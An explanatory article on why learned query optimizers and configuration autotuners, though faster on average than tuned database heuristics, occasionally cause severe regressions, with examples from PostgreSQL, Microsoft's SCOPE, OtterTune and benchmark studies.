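# Guarding against rare severe regressions when learned controllers replace tuned heuristics

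## Tuned heuristics and the learned controllers that replace them

Computer systems automatically make many operating decisions, such as which table to read first, how much memory to give a sort, and which machine runs the next job. For most of the history of computing, engineers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand and adjusted them over years in response to measurements and complaints. These rules are heuristics, which usually work well but guarantee nothing. Since the late 2010s, researchers and companies have tried to replace or steer them with machine learning. A *learned controller* makes operating decisions using a model trained on data. The *baseline* is the tuned heuristic that it replaces or steers, and engineers judge the controller against it. Learned controllers often beat the baseline on average but do worse than it in a few cases, which are called *regressions*.

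Much of the evidence comes from databases, and in particular from one component, the query optimizer.

### What a query optimizer does

A query in SQL, the standard database language, describes a result and leaves open how to compute it. Take an invented film database with three tables: `person` (1 million rows), `role` (36 million rows, one for each appearance of a person in a film) and `movie`. This query lists French films together with those of their actors who were born in Paris, are French citizens and grew up speaking French:

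```sql
SELECT person.name, movie.title
FROM   person, role, movie
WHERE  role.person_id = person.id
  AND  role.movie_id  = movie.id
  AND  person.birthplace     = 'Paris'
  AND  person.citizenship    = 'French'
  AND  person.first_language = 'French'
  AND  movie.country         = 'France';
```

The database could find the people first, then their roles, then the films, or it could start from the French films and work back. At each step it has several ways to read a table and several ways to match rows between two tables. A *query plan* is the full sequence of operations that results from these choices. Every valid plan returns the same rows, but running times can differ by orders of magnitude.

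The optimizer picks the plan, and its classic design has three parts. Leis, Gubichev and colleagues tested each part experimentally in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015). An enumerator generates candidate plans. An estimator predicts how many rows each step will produce, which is called the step's *cardinality*. A *cost model* then uses the row counts to calculate a single number for each plan, and the optimizer chooses the plan with the lowest number. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, this number is a weighted sum of the disk pages read and the data processed in memory.

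Even for the film query, choosing a join order requires estimates for `person` joined to `role` and for `role` joined to `movie`. *Learned Query Superoptimization* (2023) puts the number of plans to search for *n* tables on the order of 3ⁿ, which, ignoring constant factors, is 27 for three tables and about 130 million for seventeen.

### How a wrong row count produces a two-hour query

The estimator cannot count the rows without running the query, so it uses summary statistics and a few assumptions. The most consequential is that the conditions are independent, so the optimizer multiplies their frequencies.

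Suppose that 1 person in 400 in the table was born in Paris, 1 in 50 is a French citizen and 1 in 50 grew up speaking French. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of 1,000,000 × 1/400 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1 row. But most people born in Paris are French citizens and grew up speaking French. If 2,000 of the 2,500 people born there meet all three conditions, the estimate is too low by a factor of 2,000.

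The error carries over into the next step. PostgreSQL estimates the size of a join as

rows(A) × rows(B) ÷ max(distinct values of a, distinct values of b)

where *a* and *b* are the columns that must match. With one person estimated and a million distinct identifiers, the join with `role` should yield 1 × 36,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 36 rows. With 2,000 people of average activity it yields 72,000.

The optimizer then chooses a method for that join. PostgreSQL's manual defines a *nested-loop join* as one that scans the right-hand table once for every row found in the left-hand table. A hash join instead loads the smaller input into a lookup table in memory and reads the larger input once. If only one person matches, both methods read `role` once, but the hash join must also build its lookup table. The nested loop therefore looks slightly faster, and the optimizer picks it. At run time, 2,000 people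 match, so the database reads `role` 2,000 times, or 72 billion rows in total. At ten million rows a second, that takes two hours, while the hash join would have taken about four seconds.

Leis and colleagues examined the queries that did not finish in reasonable time on PostgreSQL. Most were slow because a very low row estimate had led the optimizer to choose a nested-loop join without an index lookup. PostgreSQL compares plans only by estimated cost. For example, it would choose a nested loop estimated at 1,000,000 over a hash join estimated at 1,000,001, even though the possible gain is tiny and the possible loss is enormous.

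Bad estimates are also common. Leis and colleagues wrote 113 queries over real film data, a set now known as the Join Order Benchmark, and compared the estimates of five database systems with the true counts. Errors by a factor of 1,000 or more were routine. PostgreSQL was off by at least a factor of ten on 16% of its estimates for one join, 32% for two joins and 52% for three. Correlations between tables are the worst problem. For example, actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films, and none of the five systems could detect such a link. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the benchmark, quotes Guy Lohman, who spent his career on IBM's optimizers. He put the cost model's own error at 30% at most for a given cardinality, but said the cardinality estimates can be off by many orders of magnitude.

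### Indexes, knobs and hints

Administrators have three main ways to change what the optimizer does without rewriting it.

An *index* is an auxiliary structure that lets the database find the rows with a given value without reading the whole table. With an index on `role.person_id`, the nested loop above makes 2,000 quick lookups and fetches 72,000 rows, which avoids the disaster. But indexes also add candidate plans, which leaves more room for error. In the 2015 experiments, adding more indexes sped up the workload overall, but 40% of queries then took twice as long as they would have with correct row counts.

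A *knob* is a configuration setting, such as the amount of memory a single operation may use. PostgreSQL's default for this setting was a few megabytes, and Leis and colleagues raised it to two gigabytes so that hash joins could stay in memory. The weights in the cost model are also knobs. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, changing them after just a few experiments is very risky because they are meant to be averages over everything an installation runs.

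A *hint* switches part of the optimizer on or off, or constrains it, but the optimizer still builds the plan. PostgreSQL long offered few such controls, but version 19, released on 19 November 2026, included a module for them called *pg_plan_advice* (PostgreSQL, 2026). For the film query, the hint `HASH_JOIN(person)` requires a hash join that loads the `person` table into memory. According to its documentation, the module works by ruling out alternatives, so the result is always a plan that the optimizer would have considered anyway. A hint can therefore make a query slow but cannot make its answer wrong.

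A hint can make a query very slow. For example, it may prevent the optimizer from changing the plan when the data change. In an example from the documentation, a hint names a table that the query does not contain. The optimizer then disables the direct joins between the real tables and falls back on a nested loop where it had previously chosen a hash join. In the commit message reproduced in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19* (2026), Robert Haas, who wrote the module, advised users to "think twice and perhaps three times" before constraining the optimizer.

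### Why the heuristics are a strong baseline

A query optimizer can choose good plans for most queries even when its estimates are routinely wrong by a factor of 1,000. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) found that most queries in the Join Order Benchmark ran in close to the time they would take with perfect estimates, and that just 20 of the 113 queries doubled the total running time. A wrong estimate often affects a part of the query that takes little time, or inflates the estimates for competing plans by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

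Errors in tuned heuristics can also cancel each other out. PostgreSQL undercounts distinct values in large tables, which raises its join estimates, while its independence assumption lowers them. When Leis and colleagues supplied the true distinct counts in 2015, the underestimation got worse. Heuristics have been tuned for decades with such offsetting errors in place, so correcting one error alone can make queries that used to run well perform badly.

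The tuning consists largely of rules meant to prevent disasters. When Leis and colleagues forbade nested-loop joins without an index, every timeout disappeared and no query became slower. They then let the database resize its in-memory hash tables at run time, a change that PostgreSQL adopted in version 9.5. With both changes, fewer than 4% of queries took more than twice as long as they did with true row counts. This test used few indexes; the 40% figure above comes from the same setup with more indexes. More recently, PostgreSQL 19 turns off by default a feature that compiles parts of a query to machine code, because the cost estimates that triggered it had proved unreliable.

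So a learned controller has to beat the cost formula and all the patches people have added to it. Even this patched baseline fails at times. PostgreSQL Europe's *pg_plan_advice*, the abstract of an October 2026 conference talk, describes the optimizer switching from a fast plan to an extremely slow one, sometimes without warning.

### Four ways learning enters

*Neo* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2019) went furthest in replacing the query optimizer. Neo first collected plans from PostgreSQL's optimizer for a sample of queries, ran them and recorded their times. It then trained a neural network to predict, from a partly built plan, how long the finished plan would take. For each new query, Neo searched for the plan with the shortest predicted time, ran it, added the measured time to its records and retrained the network. It kept the hand-written rules that ensure queries return correct answers.

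After its first round of training, Neo's query plans were up to about 2.5 times slower than those of the database's own optimizer. After 100 rounds, the average running time of its plans for the Join Order Benchmark was 60% of that of PostgreSQL's. Neo needed to start by learning from plans borrowed from an existing optimizer. When Marcus and colleagues trained it without them, they cut off every query at a limit such as five minutes, because a bad plan can run for hours. The cutoff made a seven-minute plan indistinguishable from a one-week plan, and Neo had not caught up after three weeks of training.

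Neo made some queries up to 40 seconds faster but made one, query 24a, 8.5 seconds slower. Marcus and colleagues then retrained it to improve each query relative to PostgreSQL instead of minimising total query time. Only one query still got slower, by 43 milliseconds, but the total saving fell by about two fifths, from nearly 500 seconds to 289.

Neo remained a research system. It handled a restricted class of queries, and a model trained on one database did not transfer to another. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) states that replacing an entire optimizer is not possible in a real system. *Query Optimization in the Wild*, a June 2026 review by Tian, also a Microsoft researcher, calls replacing the whole optimizer a "heart transplant" and considers a "pacemaker", which assists the existing optimizer, more feasible. The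 other three ways all assist the existing optimizer.

A learned model can replace just the optimizer's row-count estimates and leave the rest of the optimizer unchanged. Some models learn from past queries and their true row counts, while others learn directly from the data. SQL Server includes a limited version of this approach. When a repeating query's actual row counts differ from the estimates, SQL Server changes how strongly it assumes the query's conditions are correlated. If it assumed full correlation, it would base the estimate on the rarest condition alone, which would raise the film query's estimate from 1 to 2,500, close to the true count of 2,000.

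More accurate row-count estimates can lead a query optimizer to choose worse plans. Leis and colleagues recount in *Still Asking* that IBM's LEO project, which fed observed row counts back into the optimizer, ran into this problem early on. Once the optimizer has the true, high count for a plan it has run, an untried plan with a falsely low count looks better, so the optimizer switches to it.

A model can steer the old optimizer from outside by choosing hints for each query, and the optimizer then builds the plan within the limits those hints set. Bao, a successor to Neo, introduced this approach on PostgreSQL. For the film query, the model would only have to learn that turning off nested loops helps.

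**Tuning indexes or knobs.** A model changes the conditions the optimizer works under, such as which indexes exist, how data is laid out on disk, and how much memory an operation gets. Amazon Redshift, for example, uses machine learning to help decide which precomputed query results to store. These changes can affect more queries than a hint does. An index on `role` changes the optimizer's options for every query that touches the table, and a server-wide memory setting affects every query, including those the model never saw in training.

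### SCOPE

Several of the best-documented deployments took place on SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for processing very large data sets. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, each a script in a language similar to SQL, on hundreds of thousands of machines. Its optimizer, which Microsoft derived from SQL Server's in 2008, has 256 rules for transforming plans, some of them off by default because they are experimental or too sensitive to bad estimates. According to Tian, engineers also added rules to stop runaway jobs, banning joins that pair every row of one table with every row of another and capping the output of other joins. Users override the defaults with handwritten hints on up to 9% of jobs a day, even though writing a good hint takes deep knowledge of the system and much trial and error.

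More than 60% of SCOPE jobs are *recurring jobs*, which run repeatedly with the same structure on new data. This repetition makes learning practical because earlier runs are evidence about later ones. Queries also repeat outside Microsoft. In a year of logs from another cluster, *Learned Query Superoptimization* found nearly 11,000 query templates that were in use for six months to a year. These templates used 31% of the cluster's resources, and the median one ran more than 100,000 times.

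Even a small improvement to a query template that runs 100,000 times adds up, but a bad plan also repeats on every run unless something intervenes. A job that runs only once a night may have a deadline that a single bad plan would make it miss. When a learned controller replaces a tuned heuristic, what protects the few cases that it makes much worse?

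## Why a better average can hide severe regressions

### The regression ratio

To say that a learned controller made a job slower, an engineer has to compare the run that happened with one that did not. The *regression ratio* for a case is

r = time under the learned choice ÷ time under the baseline

for the same job, on the same data and under the same conditions. Any ratio above 1 is a regression. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, make the same comparison but let the user choose what to measure. This matters because a plan can finish sooner while occupying twice as many machines.

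Most studies count only ratios well above 1. Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 1.5 in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*. In their Microsoft data, 6.35% of queries regressed by that measure while total time fell 47%. In *PerfGuard*, Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues (2021) use a different scale, (c − c′) ÷ (c + c′), where c is the cost of the default plan and c′ the cost of the changed one. The scale runs from −1 (worst regression) to 1 (greatest improvement). When they ran 4,000 SCOPE jobs with and without learned row counts, they found a marked outlier near −0.8, which corresponds to r = 9.

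Because r compares times under the same conditions, the change in a job's time from one day to the next doesn't show whether it regressed. Suppose a job took 10 minutes yesterday under the baseline and 20 minutes today under the learned controller, because its input doubled overnight. If the baseline would also have needed 20 minutes today, then r = 1 and nothing regressed. If instead the input shrank and the job took 8 minutes where the baseline would have taken 4, then r = 2, even though the job ran faster than yesterday. Logs hold only one of the two times, so engineers must estimate the other or run the job again. Reruns can also mislead. In *Finding Performance Issues in Database Systems by Exploiting Dormant Code Paths* (2026), ordinary fluctuation at first produced around 30% false performance issues.

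How severe a regression is depends on the ratio r, but also on the time lost, how often the query runs and whether anything is waiting for it. Database Health's *Plan Regressions*, a page by a maker of monitoring tools, compares two queries. One slows from 2 to 8 milliseconds (r = 4), which matters to no one. The other slows from 200 to 260 milliseconds (r = 1.3) but runs four million times a day, which adds about 67 hours of running time daily, and the page calls it "the outage". Both are regressions by the definition above, although the second is below the 1.5 threshold.

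A poor baseline makes the controller look better than it is. For one query in TPC-DS, a standard benchmark, PostgreSQL's own plan took 51 minutes, while *Finding Performance Issues in Database Systems by Exploiting Dormant Code Paths* uncovered an alternative that took 8 seconds. A controller that found a 40-minute plan would have r = 0.78, which counts as an improvement, even though its plan takes 300 times as long as the 8-second one. *JOB-Complex* (2025), a benchmark built to be harder than the Join Order Benchmark, also found that PostgreSQL frequently chose plans that took 10 seconds or more when the best plan took less than one.

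Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?*, avoid this problem by dividing by the cost of the best plan, which gives a ratio called *regret*. For a deployment decision, though, the baseline is the right denominator, because it is what users would otherwise get. The regression count then depends on the baseline, so a low count against a weak baseline is poor evidence that the count would be low against a well-tuned one.

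### Averages, percentiles and the worst case

Regressions can be measured by their *frequency*, the share of cases whose ratio exceeds some threshold, and their *severity*, how much those cases lose. An average combines the two and offsets them against the gains.

Suppose 1,000 jobs each take 10 minutes under the baseline. Under a learned controller, 990 of them take 8 minutes and the other 10 take 100 minutes.

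| Measure | Baseline | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 10,000 min | 8,920 min |
| Mean | 10 min | 8.92 min |
| Median | 10 min | 8 min |
| 99th percentile (990th job, fastest first) | 10 min | 8 min |
| Maximum | 10 min | 100 min |
| Jobs that slow tenfold | – | 10 (1%) |

Total time falls by 10.8%. Under Weng and colleagues' definitions, the total benefit is 990 × 2 = 1,980 minutes and the total regression is 10 × 90 = 900 minutes. The ten slowed jobs could each have taken up to 208 minutes, nearly 21 times as long as before, without pushing total time above its original level.

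High percentiles, which engineers often check to catch what the mean misses, can also hide regressions. Here the 99th percentile improves by a fifth, though one more slow job would have pushed it to 100 minutes. Percentiles also compare positions in a ranking, not the same job before and after, so a one-minute job that slows to seven minutes goes unnoticed among jobs that take eight. *Training-Free Query Optimization via LLM-Based Plan Similarity* (2025) reports a 90th-percentile time 24.7% lower than the default optimizer's and a 21.1% speed-up of the whole workload, yet on average 20% of queries slowed down.

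The maximum does reveal the problem in the table, but it depends on a single job. If one job already took three hours under the baseline, the maximum would not change when a different job went from one minute to two hours. Only the individual jobs' ratios, together with the minutes lost, show both how often and how much the controller does harm.

Two methods can slow down almost the same number of queries by very different amounts. *LEARNT* (2026) compares methods for estimating how many rows match a text pattern, using 57 queries from the Join Order Benchmark that took PostgreSQL 1,206 seconds in total. With SSCard, 49 of the 57 queries got slower, by 17.4% on average, but total time still fell by 2%. With CLIQUE, 48 got slower, by 2,255% on average, and total time rose to 3,192 seconds. The two methods look nearly equal if we only count regressions. Total time distinguishes them, but it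 doesn't show that SSCard slowed most queries.

Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) write in *RELOAD* that most published evaluations of learned optimizers lead with workload totals. When they tested Balsa, a learned optimizer, query by query, it performed worse than PostgreSQL on about 58% of 26 test queries.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A regression rate that looks negligible in a test can be unmanageable in production. At 300,000 jobs a day, a plausible load for SCOPE, a severe regression in 1 of every 10,000 jobs causes 30 incidents a day, or almost 11,000 a year. A test of 1,000 jobs would probably miss the problem, since the chance of seeing no failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

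How much testing would rule out such a rate? If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in which a particular complication had not yet occurred.

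To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, an engineer therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the engineer needs about 47,000 runs. Completing all 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark without a failure only puts an upper bound of 2.7% on the rate, which at SCOPE's scale would allow some 8,000 incidents a day.

The bound is an upper limit and makes a bad estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in later predictions and decisions. For example, if one controller has 1,000 clean runs and another has 10,000, the second's bound is ten times lower only because it was tested more, and nothing in the records suggests that it is safer.

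The derivation assumes independent runs, but runs of a recurring job are not independent because they share a script and usually a plan. *Cost Models for Big Data Query Processing* (2020) plots 150 instances of a single hourly SCOPE job, about six days of runs. A test of 200 such jobs, each run 150 times, has 30,000 runs. If all the runs of a job succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 200 trials, and the ceiling is 1.5% of jobs instead of 0.01%.

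The rule also assumes that the test cases come from the same population as future work. Ammerlaan and colleagues report that engineers re-ran tens of thousands of jobs before each release of the SCOPE optimizer. That is about the right number, but the engineers picked the jobs by hand for business importance or variety, so the sample did not represent the whole workload. Even a representative sample goes out of date. Tian says companies hesitate to deploy learned optimizers partly because models trained on past data may cause regressions as workloads change.

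A change of workload can turn a learned controller's improvement into a regression. *LQRS* (2025) tested the learned optimizer Lero against the standard optimizer of Spark SQL, a system for querying large data sets. Lero cut total time from 13,149 to 4,232 seconds on the STACK benchmark but raised it from 5,821 to 33,212 seconds on the Join Order Benchmark. Similarly, a controller's earlier clean runs may not predict its behavior after retraining, because the old model produced them.

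### Where the regressions come from

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, or the average running time of its choices, over the training cases. An adjustment that makes 9,999 queries one second faster and one query two hours slower saves 9,999 seconds and loses 7,200, so training keeps it. Ammerlaan and colleagues name this among the reasons for regressions on SCOPE, where workloads vary widely. The objective can be changed, but when Marcus and colleagues trained Neo to improve every query, the total saving fell by two fifths.

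Limited data and model capacity make the problem worse because the resulting errors are not spread evenly. Weng and colleagues found that a model's predictions were reliable for some clusters of plans and unreliable for others, even on familiar queries. More training does not always help a given query. Lee and colleagues saw queries speed up during training and later slow down again, which they attribute to the difficulty of working out which of a plan's many decisions were responsible for its running time.

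A log of past queries mostly contains plans that the baseline chose. A learned controller is useful only if it sometimes chooses differently, and then it has to rely on predictions about plans that the log may not cover. Weng and colleagues call a plan *unexpected* if it has a feature value, such as a join between two particular tables, that never occurred in training. On the TPC-H benchmark, Lero's predictions were poor for most unexpected plans.

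A learned model that works well in testing can work badly alongside another learned model. Suppose an optimizer's row counts are usually ten times too low, and a cost model trained on them learns to compensate by a factor of ten. If engineers then install an accurate estimator, the compensation becomes a tenfold error. Ammerlaan and colleagues warn that a learned cost model may behave differently when it receives learned row counts. PostgreSQL's heuristics have similar offsetting errors.

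### The optimizer's curse

The remaining cause would apply even if every estimate were right on average. An optimizer picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost. A plan can have the lowest estimate because it is good or because its cost has been underestimated, so this rule favours underestimated plans. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions.

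If 48 plans are equally good, and each estimate is the true time plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then the plan with the lowest estimate is the one with the most negative error. On average, that error is about −2.2σ. If every plan takes 10 minutes and σ is 2 minutes, the lowest estimate averages about 5.5 minutes, but the job still takes 10. The effect grows slowly with the number of options. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 standard deviations for 4 options and 1.77 for 16.

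Nobody loses time in this example because no better plan was available. The curse causes regressions when the controller can estimate the baseline's plan accurately but not the alternatives. Suppose the baseline's plan takes 10 minutes and the controller knows this exactly. The other 47 plans all take 15 minutes, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The lowest of the 47 estimates averages about 8.3 minutes. It falls below 10 minutes about nine times out of ten, and the controller then replaces a 10-minute plan with a 15-minute one.

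The curse is weaker when the options really differ or when their estimates share the same error. For an example with three options, a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equal, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. If a busy server makes every estimate 20% too low, the ranking stays the same, so only errors specific to individual plans bias the choice.

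Hu and Tang measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

Ordinary query optimizers suffer from the curse too. *Robust Plan Evaluation based on Approximate Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2024) points out that they compare estimated costs as if the estimates had no uncertainty.

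A new model underestimates the cost of different plans than the old formula did, and nobody has written rules against those plans yet. The old formula is a weighted sum, so it gives more work a higher cost, but a neural network can assign a low cost to an enormous plan unless its designers prevent this.

Searching longer using a learned model's predictions can make the outcome worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied planners that use a neural network to predict the results of their actions. Longer searches cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, but on one task the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 28% after 60. Keeping every action within the range of the training data helped only partly, because familiar actions could still combine into a sequence that the network mispredicted. A filter that checks query plans for unfamiliar feature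 values could likewise miss bad combinations of familiar values.

Standard accuracy tests give little warning of severe regressions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated, built on data from randomised trials and tested on separate data. The choice it rates best still achieves nothing, because optimizing moves to a region where the model is much less accurate than it was on the test data. The example is theoretical, but measurements on databases also suggest that accuracy is a poor guide. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took four published estimators, whose row counts were often far off, and examined which queries got costly plans. The size of a query's estimation errors hardly predicted this (a rank correlation of 0.05), while the variation in cost among its possible plans predicted it much better (0.54).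 When they fed the estimates to PostgreSQL, one query took 32.6 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds using the true counts.

Unlike a fixed formula, a learned controller can record the true time of a plan it underestimated and avoid that plan in future. But each correction requires a bad run, after which another underestimated plan may look best, as in IBM's LEO project. In the example with 47 slow alternatives, about two on average look faster than the baseline's plan, so the controller would make about two bad runs before it settled on the right plan. Those runs matter little for a query that runs 100,000 times, but a job that runs only once gets the bad plan and no benefit from the correction.

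## What happened when learned optimizers and autotuners were deployed

Microsoft tried machine learning in four parts of SCOPE, and Ammerlaan and colleagues report regressions from all four: learned row counts, learned cost models, a learned *degree of parallelism* (how many workers share a job) and hints that steer the planner. They give no rates, so readers can't tell whether one component was safer than another. Engineers may also have caught some of the regressions in test runs before customers saw them. Even so, few companies have published anything as specific.

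Microsoft's usual ways of releasing an optimizer change worked poorly for learned components. Engineers could re-run jobs before the release, but then they had to investigate hundreds of regressions by hand. They could enable a feature for one tier of customers at a time, but key customers in each tier had to agree first, and they wanted to know which regressions to expect and how Microsoft would handle them. Or they could enable it for everyone and exempt jobs as complaints came in, but that risked swamping the support staff with incident reports. Engineers didn't understand the effects of learned models well enough for either of the last two methods to work. Microsoft therefore built PerfGuard, which predicts which jobs a change will slow down.

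### What vendors have shipped

Commercial databases have adopted machine learning, but only in limited ways. Tian describes features from Microsoft (SQL Server), Google (BigQuery), Amazon (Redshift) and Databricks.

| Feature | What it learns from | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Server cardinality feedback | Estimated and actual row counts of a repeating query | How strongly the estimator assumes that the query's conditions are correlated (three settings) |
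| SQL Server parallelism feedback | Earlier runs of a repeating query | How many workers run that query |
| BigQuery history-based optimizations | Earlier query executions | Certain parts of the plan, such as which input of a hash join goes into the lookup table, and the number of workers |
| Redshift automated materialized views | Monitoring of the workload | Which precomputed query results the database stores |
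| Databricks predictive optimization | Not specified | How the system collects and maintains table statistics |

The two SQL Server features barely learn in the usual sense. Each adjusts one setting for one repeating query based on that query's own runs, so it never has to predict how an unseen query will behave. A wrong setting can still produce a bad plan, but the harm is limited to that query. BigQuery's feature can alter more of the plan, but only in a set of specific ways. Redshift and Databricks change the existing optimizer's inputs, which can affect many queries at once.

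These features all assist the old optimizer, and so does QO-Advisor, which recommends hints on SCOPE. Tian adds that a successful feature usually needs a thorough record of past queries and a way to feed results back.

Tian's review gives no regression rates for the shipped features it lists, and vendors have little reason to publish any. The list would also leave out any feature that a vendor tried internally and dropped, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. The SCOPE regressions became public in a paper that introduced a remedy for them, and a company without a remedy has less reason to publish its regressions.

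In June 2026 Tian still described the industry as hesitant to put learned query optimization into production, as in the first version of the review in October 2025. Besides changing workloads, one reason is that production systems are far more complex than research prototypes. Vendors also need to explain and debug a plan when a customer complains, which many learned models don't allow, and they have to pay for training the model and running it on each query. Tian calls the use of language models inside the core optimizer "experimental at best", because choosing a plan requires low latency, repeatable behavior and absolute correctness. This is one Microsoft researcher's reading of the industry, not a survey, but it fits the cautious design of the systems that have shipped.

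### How a knob tuner proposes settings

Tuning a database's configuration knobs looks easier than choosing its query plans. A database has only a few hundred knobs, their settings change rarely, and a tuner can test a setting before anyone relies on it. OtterTune, which began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-documented attempt to automate this tuning.

Its original method is a form of *Bayesian optimization*. The tuner treats performance as an unknown function of the settings and fits a model called a Gaussian process to the settings tried so far. For any new combination, the model returns a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is larger the less the combination resembles earlier trials. The tuner then scores each candidate x:

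score(x) = predicted gain(x) + w × uncertainty(x)

The tuner starts from several random points, climbs from each to the nearest peak in the score, and proposes the settings at the highest peak. The database runs a workload with those settings, the tuner adds the measurement to its data, and the cycle repeats. The weight w controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the model predicts that configuration A will save 30% of running time, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and that B will save 20%, with an uncertainty of 15. With w = 1, the uncertainty is added in full, so A scores 32, B scores 35, and B runs next. B may save 40%, or it may make everything slower. The designers add this optimism on purpose, whereas the optimizer's curse favors overrated options by accident. Trying an uncertain setting gives the model more information, so the method includes some bad trials.

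### A field study at a bank

Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, measured how bad those trials get. In 2020 they ran OtterTune at the French bank Société Générale, on the Oracle database behind its internal ticketing system. They used five copies of the database, each over a terabyte, instead of the live one, and replayed a ten-minute recording of real work containing 230,000 queries. After each trial they restored the data and restarted Oracle with new settings.

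The bank's administrators had a pre-tuned configuration for each type of workload, and one of them had adjusted the relevant one further for this application. The best learned configuration still cut the total time the database spent on requests by 45% compared with that baseline.

Each tuning session took 150 trials, or three to five days. With poor settings, the ten-minute recording could take several hours to replay, so the researchers cancelled any replay that passed 45 minutes. They cancelled 1.8% of replays with the Gaussian process, 8.7% with a neural network, and 12.9% and 26.8% with two tuners based on reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward. That is about 3 to 40 cancelled replays per session, depending on the tuner. When they spread the trials evenly over all possible settings, without learning, they cancelled 32.4%, so all the learned tuners avoided bad settings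 better than this baseline, though one was only slightly better.

Some replays were slow because the bank's servers shared their storage with other users, not because of the settings. The same configuration on the same machine could vary in performance by a factor of four, so Van Aken and colleagues had to run each final configuration nine times, on three machines, to compare them fairly.

Some settings stopped the database altogether. Oracle would not start if a memory setting exceeded the machine's physical memory, or if more than half of a certain memory pool was reserved for large objects. An oversized buffer cache was worse because Oracle allocates that memory gradually, so the database passed its start-up checks and then crashed in the middle of the work.

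Crashes also distort the training data. A database that crashes halfway handles fewer requests and so spends less total time on them. A model trained on that raw total would predict excellent performance for the settings that caused the crash. Van Aken and colleagues gave every failed configuration a score twice as bad as the worst one seen so far. For cancelled replays, they scaled up the measurements according to the share of transactions that had finished.

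Even a completed search sometimes ended with a configuration worse than the baseline. When OtterTune chose for itself which 20 knobs to tune, one of the reinforcement-learning tuners failed to beat the administrators' configuration in any of its three sessions, and every other method failed to beat it in at least one of three. Van Aken and colleagues attributed this partly to unusually noisy storage that month. That is plausible, but many customers also have noisy storage.

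These trials all ran on copies of the database, so they didn't delay any bank employee's tickets. This approach requires a cloned database, a recorded workload and hardware similar to the live system's. OnlineTune, a later research system, tunes the live database instead, so it has to avoid trying bad settings as it searches.

### What became of OtterTune

Andy Pavlo, Dana Van Aken and Bohan Zhang turned the project into a company in 2020. *Databases! Pandemic! Funding! A look back and a look forward* (Pavlo, 2022) reported a $12 million funding round led by Intel Capital and Race Capital. Pavlo's speaker biography at Data Council, a conference for data engineers, dates the company to 2020–2024 and says it "died an untimely death".

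None of these accounts attributes problems to a bad configuration. Zhang's conference slides for OtterTune state that automated tuning worked better in the real world than in the lab, and that the biggest challenge was on the business side. They also say that tuning production databases safely is "not only a ML problem" and needs limits on each knob, a schedule for when tuning may happen, and explanations of the recommendations. The three types of model OtterTune supported performed about equally well, which suggests that the choice of model mattered less than the safeguards.

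One result from the field study may help explain the business problem. On TPC-C, a standard benchmark for transaction processing, setting just two memory and log knobs according to the manual gave 75–95% of the performance of the learned configurations, so a customer with a simple workload could get most of the benefit for free. The 45% gain came from a more complicated database, where there was more left to tune.

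### Five learned optimizers against PostgreSQL

Benchmarks can't show what happens to customers, but outsiders can run them, so the results depend less on what vendors disclose. In *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023) ran the same tests on PostgreSQL and five learned optimizers: Neo, Bao, Balsa, LEON and HybridQO. Results from earlier papers couldn't be compared because each paper used different hardware, database settings and test queries.

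The choice of test queries matters because the Join Order Benchmark's 113 queries come from only 33 templates. Queries 1a to 1d, for example, join the same tables and differ only in their filters. An optimizer that trained on 1a, 1b and 1c has a head start on 1d. Lehmann and colleagues therefore divided the queries in different ways:

- *Leave one out*: one query from each template goes into the test set, and its siblings stay in training. They expected this to be the easiest.
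- *Random*: 20% of queries go into the test set regardless of template.
- *Base query*: all the queries from a template go to the same side, so every test query has an unfamiliar structure. They expected this to be the hardest.

They ran each query three times and timed the third run, when the data was already in memory. They also counted the time an optimizer spends choosing a plan, which many evaluations leave out. On the easiest division of the Join Order Benchmark, the results were roughly these:

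| Optimizer | Time for the test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 30 seconds | None |
| HybridQO | Slightly less than PostgreSQL | About 20 hours |
| Bao | 30 seconds, plus 8.5 seconds of extra planning | About 2 hours |
| Neo | 93 seconds | 20–40 hours |
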